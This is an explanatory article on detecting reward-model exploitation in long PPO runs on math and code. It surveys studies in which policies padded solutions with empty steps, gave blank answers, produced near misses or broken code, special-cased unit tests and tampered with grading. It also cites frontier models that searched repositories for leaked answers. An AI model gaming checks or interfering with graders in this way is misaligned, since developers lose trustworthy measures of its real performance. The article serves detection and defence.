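# Testing whether a policy exploits its reward model in long PPO runs on code and math

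## PPO training against a reward model, and what it means to exploit it

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Developers use it to improve a language model after its initial training. The model, called the policy, answers a batch of problems, the answers are scored, and PPO updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second neural network trained on examples to rate answers.

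A reward model only approximates what its developers want. PPO reinforces whatever changes in the answers raise the score, so a policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates instead of better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking or, where the reward is a learned network, exploiting the reward model. The average score alone won't reveal the problem, since it rises whether the answers are improving or just overrated. Code and math are convenient places to look for it because a tester can compare the score with whether the program works or the final answer is right.

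### One round of PPO

A prompt might ask for a Python function that returns the length of the longest run of equal values in a list. A round of PPO starts with the policy writing responses to this prompt and many others. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) sampled a batch of 512 responses per round when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve math problems using Python code.

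For the example prompt, the policy might write two functions, a correct one and one that ignores any run reaching the end of the list. The reward model takes the prompt and each response as input and returns a number, without executing the code. It might return 1.8 for the correct function and −0.4 for the faulty one (these scores are invented).

Next comes a deduction for drift. The training software keeps a frozen copy of the starting model. For each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, it compares the log-probability under the policy with the log-probability under the frozen copy. The sum of these differences over the response is a one-sample estimate of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. If the sum for the correct function is 15 and the penalty coefficient β is 0.02, the initial value in the runs of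 Nath and colleagues, the deduction is 0.3 and a reward of 1.5 remains. Training therefore tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy samples, r is the reward model's score and E is the average over prompts and responses. A larger β holds the policy closer to where it began. Some developers set β to zero, and then nothing in the objective itself pulls the policy back.

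A reward of 1.5 means little without an estimate of what the policy usually receives on this prompt. A value network, or critic, provides that estimate. It is trained alongside the policy to predict, at every token, how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the reward that followed minus this prediction. If the value network predicts 0.9 at the start of the response, the first token of the correct function gets an advantage of +0.6. The faulty function has a reward of −0.6 after a deduction of 0.2, so its first token gets −1.5. PPO implementations normally use a more general formula, generalized advantage estimation, in which a parameter λ sets how much weight the value network's later predictions carry. With λ = 1 and no discounting of later rewards, it reduces to the subtraction above.

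The last part of the round is the update. For each token, let ρ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε is often 0.2. Suppose a token in the correct function had probability 0.30. Its advantage is positive, so the update raises that probability, but the objective stops improving once it passes 0.36. A token with a negative advantage and the same starting probability brings no further benefit below 0.24. One batch usually feeds several such updates (four in the settings of Nath and colleagues, who cut the 512 responses into minibatches of 128), and then the policy samples afresh. Clipping restrains a single round, and over thousands of rounds a policy can still travel a long way.

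### GRPO, and PPO in current use

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a close relative of PPO, has no value network. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and standardises their rewards within that group. Every token in a response then receives the same advantage, whereas PPO can assign different advantages to different tokens.

PPO is still used alongside GRPO. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (October 2026) trained models with PPO on about 30,000 math problems and a scientific coding set of 8,178 main problems, and proposed a better value network. They were addressing a weakness in the ordinary value network, which is supposed to predict the policy's chance of success from each point in a response. To estimate the true chance well, they took partial solutions at nine points along each response, had the policy finish each one up to 128 times, and counted how often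 it succeeded. The ordinary network got the direction of change between neighbouring points right only 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) and 45.9% at the last, which is no better than guessing.

TPPO, short for Tracking-Value PPO, changes how PPO's value network predicts whether a response will succeed. By Bayes' rule, each new token shifts the log-odds of success by the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability in responses that succeed to its probability in responses that fail. Because these shifts add up, TPPO's network outputs one increment per token, sums the increments, and converts the total into a probability. The rest of PPO is unchanged. On Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven math benchmarks was 23.1% before training, 37.5% after plain PPO, 38.5% after GRPO and 45.9% after TPPO. Plain PPO and GRPO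 ended about one percentage point apart, which is some reason to think evidence from GRPO is relevant to PPO. It doesn't establish that the two exploit a flawed reward at the same rate, because the reward here was a program that checks answers and the comparison measured accuracy.

### Where the reward comes from

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one dispreferred (y⁻). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the preferred response wins:

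P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of −log P over all pairs. When the two responses have equal scores, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69; when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. In math, human judges aren't needed to decide which response is preferred. Nath and colleagues paired solutions that reached the correct final answer with solutions to the same problem that did not, and collected 257,584 pairs over 12,518 problems.

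The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score on a given problem would leave it unchanged, so a score of 1.8 is not a probability of being correct, and a rise in average reward from 1 to 2 does not translate directly into problems solved. The reward model also learned only from solutions written by another model, Mixtral-8x7B. The policy writes differently from Mixtral from the start, and its responses keep changing during PPO. Nath and colleagues offer this mismatch as a possible reason why an improved reward model helped their policy less than its better scoring had suggested.

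This reward model is an outcome reward model, which means it scores the whole solution. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, so it can identify the step where a derivation goes wrong, but training it requires labels for individual steps or some substitute for them. Other developers don't train a special reward model and instead prompt a general-purpose language model to grade the response as a judging model.

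Ordinary programs can also supply the reward. An answer matcher extracts the final answer to a math problem and compares it with a reference answer. Unit tests run the generated code and check its outputs. Wang and colleagues used an answer matcher called Math-Verify for math and code execution with a 120-second limit for coding, each returning 1 or 0. Such programs make fewer mistakes than a learned network about what they check, but their checks are limited. An answer matcher gives full reward to bad reasoning that ends in the right number, and a test suite covers only the inputs it includes. A policy can hack any of these rewards. A result from a run with unit tests therefore doesn't automatically apply to a run with an outcome reward model, even when the algorithm and the problems are the same.

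### Reward hacking and its look-alikes

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking in AI agents as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". For a training run, the definition needs to refer to change over time, so reward hacking here means raising the training reward in ways that do not improve real correctness, or that harm it. The policy does not have to intend this, because the update makes high-scoring responses more probable, including any that are wrong.

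A little arithmetic makes the definition usable. Let p be the share of responses that are correct, a the average score of the correct ones and b the average score of the incorrect ones. Then

average reward = p · a + (1 − p) · b

Suppose a run begins with p = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 0, for an average reward of 1.0, and weeks later the average is 1.5. The policy may now solve 75% of the problems, with a and b unchanged. Or it may still solve 50%, while its wrong answers score 1 on average instead of 0. The reward curve is the same in both cases. A third possibility is that a has risen to 3 because the policy now writes its correct answers in a form that the reward model favours. By the definition above, this is also reward hacking, but it is mild because it doesn't cause any wrong answers.

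As a hypothetical example of serious exploitation, suppose the preferred solutions in a reward model's training data tended to end with a check of the result. After 2,000 rounds, the policy ends every solution with the sentence "Substituting back confirms the answer", even when substituting back would refute it. The reward model's scores have risen, but the share of correct answers hasn't changed.

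Finished products still show hacking of this general kind. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of tests by an AI safety firm, agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a December news report on the same tests, gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

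Ordinary reward-model error is easy to confuse with exploitation because both involve wrong answers with high scores, but exploitation would raise the proportion of wrong answers that are overrated as training continues. If a reward model overrates one in ten wrong geometry proofs at the start of training and still overrates one in ten after 3,000 rounds, the reward is noisy but the policy has not exploited it.

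A reward model can make many errors even before PPO begins. Nath and colleagues measured how well their standard reward model separated correct from incorrect solutions at that stage. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for pure chance. The AUROC was 0.805 on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and 0.618 on MATH, which contains harder competition problems. Some of the error could come from comparing scores across different problems, which the pairwise loss never trained the model to do. But the model was also weak at ranking solutions to the same problem. When it scored 50 solutions to each MATH problem, of which 40.2% were correct on average, its top-scored solution was correct 43.8% of the time. A policy trained against such a reward model could exploit many overrated wrong answers,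 though it may not end up producing more of them.

Overfitting to the training prompts differs from hacking and can occur even when the reward is perfectly accurate. For example, a policy may see a problem about two trains 340 kilometres apart so many times that it memorises the answer. The reward model rightly gives that answer a high score, but the policy fails if the distance is changed to 360. Training reward rises without a matching gain on new problems, which resembles hacking, but repairing the reward model would not help. Hacking can also occur without overfitting. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, describes it as emerging spontaneously in frontier models "without overfitting".

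A run can also collapse because training becomes unstable. Suppose that around round 1,200 the value network's predictions go badly wrong, the updates become erratic, and the policy starts to fill its responses with closing brackets. Accuracy falls to zero. The reward model's score falls too, which distinguishes this case from exploitation. If the reward model rated strings of brackets highly, the same output would count as exploitation. A poor value network doesn't always lead to collapse. In the *TPPO* experiments, math accuracy rose by 14 points with a value network that did no better than chance.

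Real results are often harder to classify than these invented examples. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with plain PPO on scientific coding, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 70.1% on HumanEvalFix, which tests program repair, and fell from 61.9% to 57.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. The fall might reflect exploitation of weak unit tests or overfitting, but it might equally reflect a shift towards the habits of scientific code at the expense of contest code. We can't tell which from benchmark scores alone.

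### Steps and episodes

All of this depends on the length of the run, which papers measure in inconsistent units. In reinforcement learning, an episode is usually one complete attempt at a task, which for a language model means one response, but some training software uses "episode" to mean one pass through the whole set of prompts. A "step" can mean a round of sampling and updating, a single minibatch update within that round, one token, or, in work on process reward models, one line of the model's reasoning. Here it means a round of sampling and updating unless otherwise noted.

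Nath and colleagues ran PPO for "5 episodes" to see whether reward hacking would appear. Since the set has 49,815 prompts, "episode" here almost certainly means a full pass through them, though the word can also mean a single response. If each prompt received one response per pass, the run comprised about 250,000 responses, 490 rounds of sampling and 1,950 minibatch updates.

*TPPO* measures its math runs in another unit, the "actor update" (the actor is the policy), and reports checks on the value network up to update 500. Each batch held 64 prompts with eight responses apiece, and the software split it into two minibatches. If an actor update is a full round, 500 of them cover 32,000 prompts, about one pass through the training set, and 256,000 responses. If it is a minibatch update, the prompt and response counts halve. On the first reading, the two studies sampled nearly the same number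 of responses, but the policy in *TPPO* saw its problems about once and the other policy saw its problems five times. Repetition affects overfitting, and the number and size of the updates affect how far the policy can move, so no single conversion makes the two runs equivalent. Anyone reporting a long run should give the number of rounds, the responses and minibatch updates in each round, and the passes through the prompts.

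Suppose the reward in a developer's PPO run has risen without a break for several thousand rounds. The policy may be solving more problems, or the reward model may be giving higher scores to its wrong answers. The developer needs more than the reward record to tell whether the gain is real.

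## How policies exploit reward models in math and code

A policy can exploit a flaw in its reward only if it samples responses that trigger the flaw, because PPO works by making responses the policy has already sampled more probable. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on badly specified rewards, although its experiments used instruction-following tasks, not code. A tester therefore needs to know both which responses the reward overrates and how easily the policy could come to produce them.

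### Padding a solution with empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on math problems with two rewards. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model scored each step of the solution between 0 and 1. PPO added up these step scores. After one pass through the training problems, accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2%.

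The policy had learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. When the prompt asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the response contained steps such as "Establish formula" and "Solve" without giving a formula or solving anything, followed by steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. Its total reward was 146.42. No step can score above 1, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

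The reward model gave the first few of these steps more than 0.9 but scored the later filler much lower, at 0.12 for "ready" and 0.13 for "nothing". Because the total reward sums the step scores, even these low scores increase it. For example, a correct solution with four steps that score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94 earns 3.85 for the steps and 5 for the answer, a total of 8.85. A response with the same four steps, fifty filler steps at 0.13 and a wrong answer earns 3.85 + 6.5 = 10.35. At 0.13 each, 39 filler steps are worth more than a correct answer.

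The way Gao and colleagues labelled the reward model's training data probably contributed. For each step in a sample solution, they had another model try eight times to finish the solution from that point, and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A useless step would often be counted as correct, since it doesn't stop the other model from reaching the right answer.

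PPO easily learns this exploit because each extra step adds a little reward, so the policy can work up to a 140-step response without first sampling one by chance. Among the eight solutions the policy samples for a problem, the slightly longer ones tend to score slightly higher. PPO makes those more probable, and the next round samples from the updated policy. Gao and colleagues saw both the number of steps and the length of responses rise sharply. A tester can also track the average score per step, which falls as low-scoring filler accumulates, even though the total is rising. The average may not fall if the policy repeats a high-scoring step, so the tester needs to measure the share of repeated steps separately.

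An outcome reward model has no step scores to accumulate. When Gao and colleagues added its score to the correctness reward, accuracy was 30.57%, against 30.58% with the correctness reward alone. They suspect that the outcome score added no information beyond the correctness check. The result doesn't show that an outcome reward model is safe on its own, because the correctness reward was present throughout. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study by Havrilla and colleagues in which PPO with a reward model made performance worse.

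### Two ways to stop repetition from adding up

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, Clip and Delta, which change how the step scores enter the reward and leave the reward model alone. Write r_k for the score of step k and K for the number of steps. Clip replaces each score with

min(r_k − η, 0)

where η is a threshold that the developer chooses. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 now earns 0, and a filler step that scores 0.13 costs 0.77. No step can earn more than zero, so adding steps can never raise the total. Clip does have a weakness in the other direction. A response with hardly any steps collects hardly any deductions, and only the correctness reward makes it worth writing a solution at all.

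Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one:

- r_k − r_{k+1} for every step before the second-to-last
- r_{K−1} for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, which the correctness reward covers

Adding these up from step k onwards gives

(r_k − r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} − r_{k+2}) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r_k

Every score except r_k is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total for the whole solution is therefore r_1, however many steps follow. Suppose the first four of five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Delta gives rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, which total 0.9. If the policy inserts fifty filler steps that each score 0.13 before the last step, the rewards become 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.47, then 49 zeros, then 0.13 and 0. The total is still 0.9. By the same formula, the credit each step receives during the update is its own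 score plus the correctness reward, whatever comes later. A filler step scores 0.13 and a good step 0.9, so the update favours the good step.

| Reward during PPO | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 24.90 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 |
| Correctness + summed step scores, after 1 pass | 11.16 |
| Correctness + normalised step scores, after 2 passes | 29.66 |
| Correctness + normalised step scores, after 5 passes | 12.36 |
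| Correctness + Clip | 30.30 |
| Correctness + Delta | 30.68 |
| Correctness + Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The best combination beat the plain correctness reward by less than one percentage point, so the repairs mainly prevented the damage. In the rows for normalised scores, normalisation, a standard rescaling of the step scores, looked almost harmless after two passes through the problems. A test that ended there would have missed the fall that began in the third pass.

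### Scoring doctored solutions before training

Gao and colleagues also devised a check that needs no training run. They took a correct solution and padded it by appending nonsense steps such as "Step done.", repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the last sentence. Then they subtracted the original's total reward from that of the padded version. If the difference is positive, padding earns more reward than a clean solution, and PPO will reinforce padding if the policy ever starts to do it.

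Summed step scores failed badly on nonsense steps and on repeated middle steps. A length penalty, which deducts a fixed amount for each step, also failed badly on both because filler that scores above the deduction still adds to the total. Length normalisation, which divides the total by the number of steps, failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough, presumably because many copies of a high-scoring sentence raise the average. Clip and Delta both held the total down, and under Clip the total kept falling as the padding grew.

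Anyone planning a long run can repeat this check in an afternoon. They should score the doctored solutions with the exact code that will compute the reward during training, including any penalty or normalisation, because the flaw in this case lay in adding the scores together and not in the individual scores. Scoring a few hundred solved problems, each with 1, 10 and 100 copies of the padding, would show whether the reward keeps climbing. The check only covers exploits that the tester thinks of, and it doesn't show whether the policy will ever produce such responses.

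### Leaving out the solution

Blank responses are also worth testing. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a process reward model trained on human labels of individual steps. They usually used RLOO, which has no value network and compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. In each training step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts and was then updated once.

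With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the policy averaged around 30% on five math benchmarks, down from 39.5% at the start. The reward model scored planning steps much higher than calculation steps that contained errors, so the policy could raise its summed reward by writing only the planning. It learned to write plans without carrying them out. Training also collapsed in a run that included correct final answers for a tenth of the problems.

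Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution is worth as much as its worst step. In practice they multiply each step's score r_i by the weight

exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

and add up the results. At their setting of T = 0.1, the lowest score takes nearly all the weight. For a solution with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4, the weighted total is about −0.4, and ten more steps at 0.8 would leave it there. They call the method PURE.

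PURE only delayed the exploitation. At step 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the process reward was still rising. The policy had begun to answer math problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Every run that relied on the process reward alone ended this way. Scoring a response by its lowest step reward doesn't prevent this, because a response with a single harmless step has no bad step to lower its score. Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward model scoring each step from the text so far, without information about whether anything follows. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes PURE as suppressing reward hacking, which overstates its success given those runs.

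Cheng and colleagues detected the exploit with a correctness check that they logged throughout each run but didn't use for training. Response length would also have hinted at the exploit, because responses got shorter rather than longer. Their benchmark scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so a reader who saw only those scores would see no sign of the problem.

Giving the policy true answers for 10% of the problems kept training stable under the minimum. It also seemed to improve accuracy, but this is less certain because most of the gain came from AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems. Accuracy on AMC23 was 82.5% with the true answers and 60% without them, while the average over the other four benchmarks barely differed, at 46.0% and 45.4%.

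The mixed reward also failed in a separate run with doubled process rewards, where the policy began to write long, highly repetitive responses that the answer matcher still marked correct. None had appeared before step 361, and by step 365 both reward and accuracy had collapsed. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses zero reward, but the policy found forms of repetition that their detector missed. The researchers saved checkpoints every 50 steps, so a tester who looked only at checkpoints would have seen a good policy at step 350 and a collapsed one at step 400. Logging at every step the share of "correct" responses that are repetitive or hit the length limit would catch the change as it starts.

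The advantage calculation can also create an exploit. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline at every step of the solution, which penalised solutions with many steps. The policy learned to write the whole solution as one step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to judge. This exploit is visible in the number of tokens per step.

Cheng and colleagues also trained with the mixed reward using PPO's usual generalized advantage estimation, and training went about as well as with RLOO. They didn't report the same comparison for the process reward alone, where the exploitation was worst, so it's unclear how far those results carry over to PPO.

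### Near misses

Wrong answers can also score well because they closely resemble right ones. *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds a small testbed from a game in which the player combines N numbers by arithmetic to reach a target K. For instance, 2, 3, 4 and 6 can make 24 through the steps 4+6=10, 10-2=8, 8*3=24. The policy was tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, but a program can check every answer and the experiment takes little compute to repeat.

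Before PPO began, the response that the reward model scored highest out of five was correct 60% of the time on puzzles of a familiar kind, close to the 61.9% that a perfect checker would have reached. PPO against this reward model improved the policy for 2,500 steps, which appear to be minibatch updates of 512 responses each. Accuracy then fell below its starting level. When PPO used the true correctness reward instead, accuracy kept improving.

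That run had no KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues had found the penalty either so strong that the policy couldn't learn or so weak that performance fell anyway. Instead, they gave a reward of −40 to any response containing a token outside the starting model's "top-p" set, the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. When they removed the −40 penalty too, accuracy quickly dropped to zero.

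The samples they print from the unrestrained policy show what the reward model was scoring:

| Numbers and target | Response | Reward model's score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 7, 6 → 24 | 6*3=18, 7-3=4, 18+4=22 | 3.28 | No |
| 3, 7, 4, 2 → 24 | 3*7=21, 4-2=2, 21+2=23 | 4.20 | No |
| 2, 2, 7, 7 → 24 | 7-2=5, 7+5=12, 2*12=24 | 6.03 | Yes |

Each wrong response follows the format, does its arithmetic correctly and lands close to the target. The correct response still scores highest, but PPO may drift towards the wrong ones partly because the policy can produce them more reliably. Suppose a serious attempt scores 6 when it succeeds and −2 when it fails, and the policy succeeds 40% of the time. The average score is then 1.2, which is lower than the 3.3 from a near miss that the policy can produce every time. Zhang and colleagues did observe that late in training the policy tended to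 stick to certain wrong responses with moderate to high scores.

Length and step counts can't detect this exploit, because right and wrong responses have the same three operations. The tester has to separate wrong answers from right ones and plot the average reward of the wrong ones over time, which requires a reliable checker. The printed sample with the highest score, 8.92, contains the line "7-7=1", but the checker marked the response correct. Unless the line is a misprint, the checker was flawed too.

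### Programs that only look right

A learned reward model can give a high score to a program that reads well but doesn't run, or to one that competently solves a different problem. In *AceCoder*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an outcome reward model on about 300,000 pairs of programs, where the preferred program in each pair passed clearly more tests. They then trained policies with Reinforce++, a relative of PPO without a value network. Some policies received the reward model's score, and others received 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

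Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base with the learned reward raised its average over several coding benchmarks from 44.4% to 49.1%, and training it with the test-based reward raised the average to 52.3%. But the learned reward lowered accuracy on some benchmarks. On the full completion set of BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 41.9% with the learned reward and rose to 48.6% with the test-based reward. On LiveCodeBench, it fell from 28.7% to 25.7% with the learned reward and hardly changed with the test-based reward.

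Zeng and colleagues attribute the learned reward's weaker results to "potential reward hacking", but they don't demonstrate it. They show no programs that scored highly but failed, and no curve of reward against correctness. An imprecise reward model would also have improved the policy less than tests did, even if the policy hadn't exploited it. When training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead, the learned reward did slightly better than tests, at 51.5% against 50.9%.

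Their method does suggest one way such a reward could go wrong. They left programs that passed no tests out of the training pairs, reasoning that many had failed over a small syntax error or a missing package. The reward model was therefore never trained on a program that didn't run, and it had little basis for giving one a low score if the variable names were sensible and the structure was familiar. The policy would easily exploit this flaw, since language models write plausible-looking code by default.

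A tester can check whether the reward model favors broken programs by running the highest-scoring ones at each checkpoint and recording how many fail to run and how many run but fail tests. The doctored-solution check also works for code. The tester can delete a necessary line from a correct program, or pair the program with the prompt for a different problem, and see whether the score drops. Developers who use a general-purpose judging model as the reward should run the same checks, because policies can exploit judging models too.

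### Passing the tests without solving the problem

With unit tests as the reward, a program that doesn't run gets no reward, and good variable names don't help. The policy can still exploit gaps in the tests. The faulty longest-run function from the earlier example gets full reward if no test includes a run at the end of the list. A function that recognises the three lists in the test suite and returns stored answers also gets full reward. The policy can only use this trick, called special-casing, if it has seen the tests or can infer them, for example from worked examples in the prompt.

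A policy can also interfere with the grading. If its program runs in the same environment as the tests, it may be able to change the test files, the function that compares outputs or the recorded result. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a simulated pipeline in which models submitted code inside a structured text object. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the models learned to alter a score field instead of doing the task.

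In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave finished frontier models problems from real software repositories, in an environment built so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for them, searching the repository's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's internal storage, then the rest of the filesystem for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui believes the models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers, which is plausible, but tests of finished models can't establish when they learned it.

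Training doesn't always find such exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, where reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. Some exploits may also be harder to learn because of how they are rewarded. Padding earns a little more reward with each added step, but tampering with a test file earns nothing until the policy has performed the whole sequence correctly. A policy that never samples the full sequence can't learn it from the reward, so a run without tampering may mean only that the policy didn't find it.

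The remedy for special-casing and weak tests is a second set of tests for the same training problems, which the policy never sees and the reward never uses. Some gap between the two pass rates is normal, but a widening gap is a warning sign. HumanEval+ adds more demanding tests to the problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark. Before any reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues' base model scored 61.6% on the original tests and 53.0% on the larger set. After training with test-based rewards, it scored 84.1% and 78.0%, narrowing the gap from 8.6 points to 6.1. Benchmark problems can't replace extra tests on the training problems, because a program that stores the answers to the training tests has none stored for HumanEval, so the benchmark wouldn't reveal the exploit.

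To detect interference, the tester can log every file that a program opens or changes, then grade the same program again in a clean copy of the environment. A program that passes only in the original environment, where it could reach the grader, has either tampered with the result or depends on something left behind there. Since Gui found that these attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, the sample chosen for inspection should include many problems that the policy used to fail and now passes.

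### Exploits and measurements

| Exploit | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Empty or repeated steps | Step count and share of repeated steps, alongside final-answer accuracy |
| Planning without solving | Share of responses with no final answer |
| Blank or irrelevant response | Share of very short responses, alongside final-answer accuracy |
| Whole solution written as one step | Tokens per step |
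| Endless repetition that the answer matcher accepts | Share of "correct" responses that are repetitive or hit the length limit |
| Near miss | Average reward of wrong answers over time |
| Plausible program that is broken or off-topic | Share of top-scoring programs that fail to run or fail tests |
| Special-casing, or errors that weak tests miss | Pass rate on unused tests for the same training problems |
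| Interference with grading | File-access logs and a second grading in a clean environment |

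## Choosing a measure of correctness that training does not use

Most of these measurements require judging which responses are correct. The tester can't use the training reward for this, because the aim is to find out whether that reward has gone wrong. The tester must therefore first choose an independent measure, meaning a judgement of correctness that plays no part in training. It has to be accurate, and its mistakes have to differ from those of the reward. If it accepted the same wrong answers as the reward model, its scores would rise along with the reward and hide the exploitation.

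### Exact answers, hidden tests, judging models and people

For math problems with a short final answer, an answer matcher takes almost no compute and rarely accepts a wrong answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common matchers on solutions from a strong open model. About 99% or more of the answers the matchers accepted were correct. But on the hardest of four datasets, the matchers rejected between 12% and 22% of correct answers, often because the notation differed from the reference answer, such as 45° instead of π/4.

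A matcher's settings also affect how many correct answers it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, cites an audit in which four matcher configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites. False rejections do limited harm if their rate stays constant, since they lower every checkpoint's score by a similar proportion. They are more harmful when the policy changes its notation during training. For example, if it switches from fractions to decimals and the matcher rejects decimals, measured accuracy falls while real accuracy holds steady, which looks like reward hacking.

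For code, the tester can use hidden unit tests that neither the policy nor the reward uses. These tests take little compute to run but a lot of work to write, and when they err, they usually accept a wrong program. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of HumanEval's tests lowered measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%. Larger suites can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, and only about half of those programs were wrong.

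A judging model can handle answers that a matcher can't parse, but it requires one model call per response. Huang and colleagues had two people label 1,000 answers, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (this measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o had the reference answer to compare against, which makes the job much easier. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without a reference answer that went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the models it judged became stronger.

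Human review is the slowest option. Reviewing 1,000 responses at two minutes each would take 33 hours, too long to repeat at every checkpoint. Human review is more useful for responses on which two faster measures disagree. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 answers on which the matcher math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model gave different verdicts, and the human labels matched o3's verdict in 94.05% of them. These answers were objects such as matrices and piecewise functions, so a matcher would probably do better on plain numbers.

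| Measure | Cost | Usual error | Independence from a learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | Almost none | Rejects correct answers in unexpected notation | High |
| Hidden unit tests | Cheap to run, expensive to write | Accept wrong programs that they don't cover | High if the policy never sees them |
| Stronger judging model | One model call per response | Accepts some empty or confident wrong answers | Doubtful, because it may share the reward model's errors |
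| Human review | Minutes per response | Overlooks slips in long solutions | High if the reviewer can't see the reward |

For math, a tester can combine three of these measures. The matcher scores every answer, a judging model rechecks the answers it rejects, and a person checks a sample of the cases where the two disagree.

### Training prompts and held-out problems

The tester should have the current policy answer a fresh sample of training prompts, then score the answers with both the training reward and the independent measure. Any difference between the two scores shows how wrong the reward is on the problems where PPO is optimising it. The tester should also apply the independent measure to the policy's answers to held-out problems, to see whether it has become better at solving problems it hasn't trained on.

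A tester needs both training prompts and held-out problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a GRPO experiment on MBPP in which leaky tests, which passed some wrong programs, inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy differed by only 0.20 points. A tester with only a held-out benchmark would have missed the faulty reward, and one with only training prompts might have assumed that the faulty reward had damaged the policy's ability. Only held-out problems can reveal memorisation, because a memorised correct answer scores well on both the reward and the independent measure.

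### The oracle-reward protocol

Huang and colleagues provide a clear example of the check on training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, using GRPO without a KL penalty on DeepscaleR, a collection of math problems. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts. A run took about three days on 32 H100 processors.

The reward came from a two-stage verifier. An answer matcher compared the final answer with the reference answer, and if it found no match, a small judging model could overrule the rejection. The judging model is given the reference answer, so its task is easier than that of a reward model that must score a solution without one.

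At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training queries, had the policy answer them, and asked GPT-4o whether the answers were correct. They call the result the oracle reward and compare it with the training reward. Repeating this check every 50 iterations would add only about 0.25% to the 409,600 responses the policy writes over those iterations.

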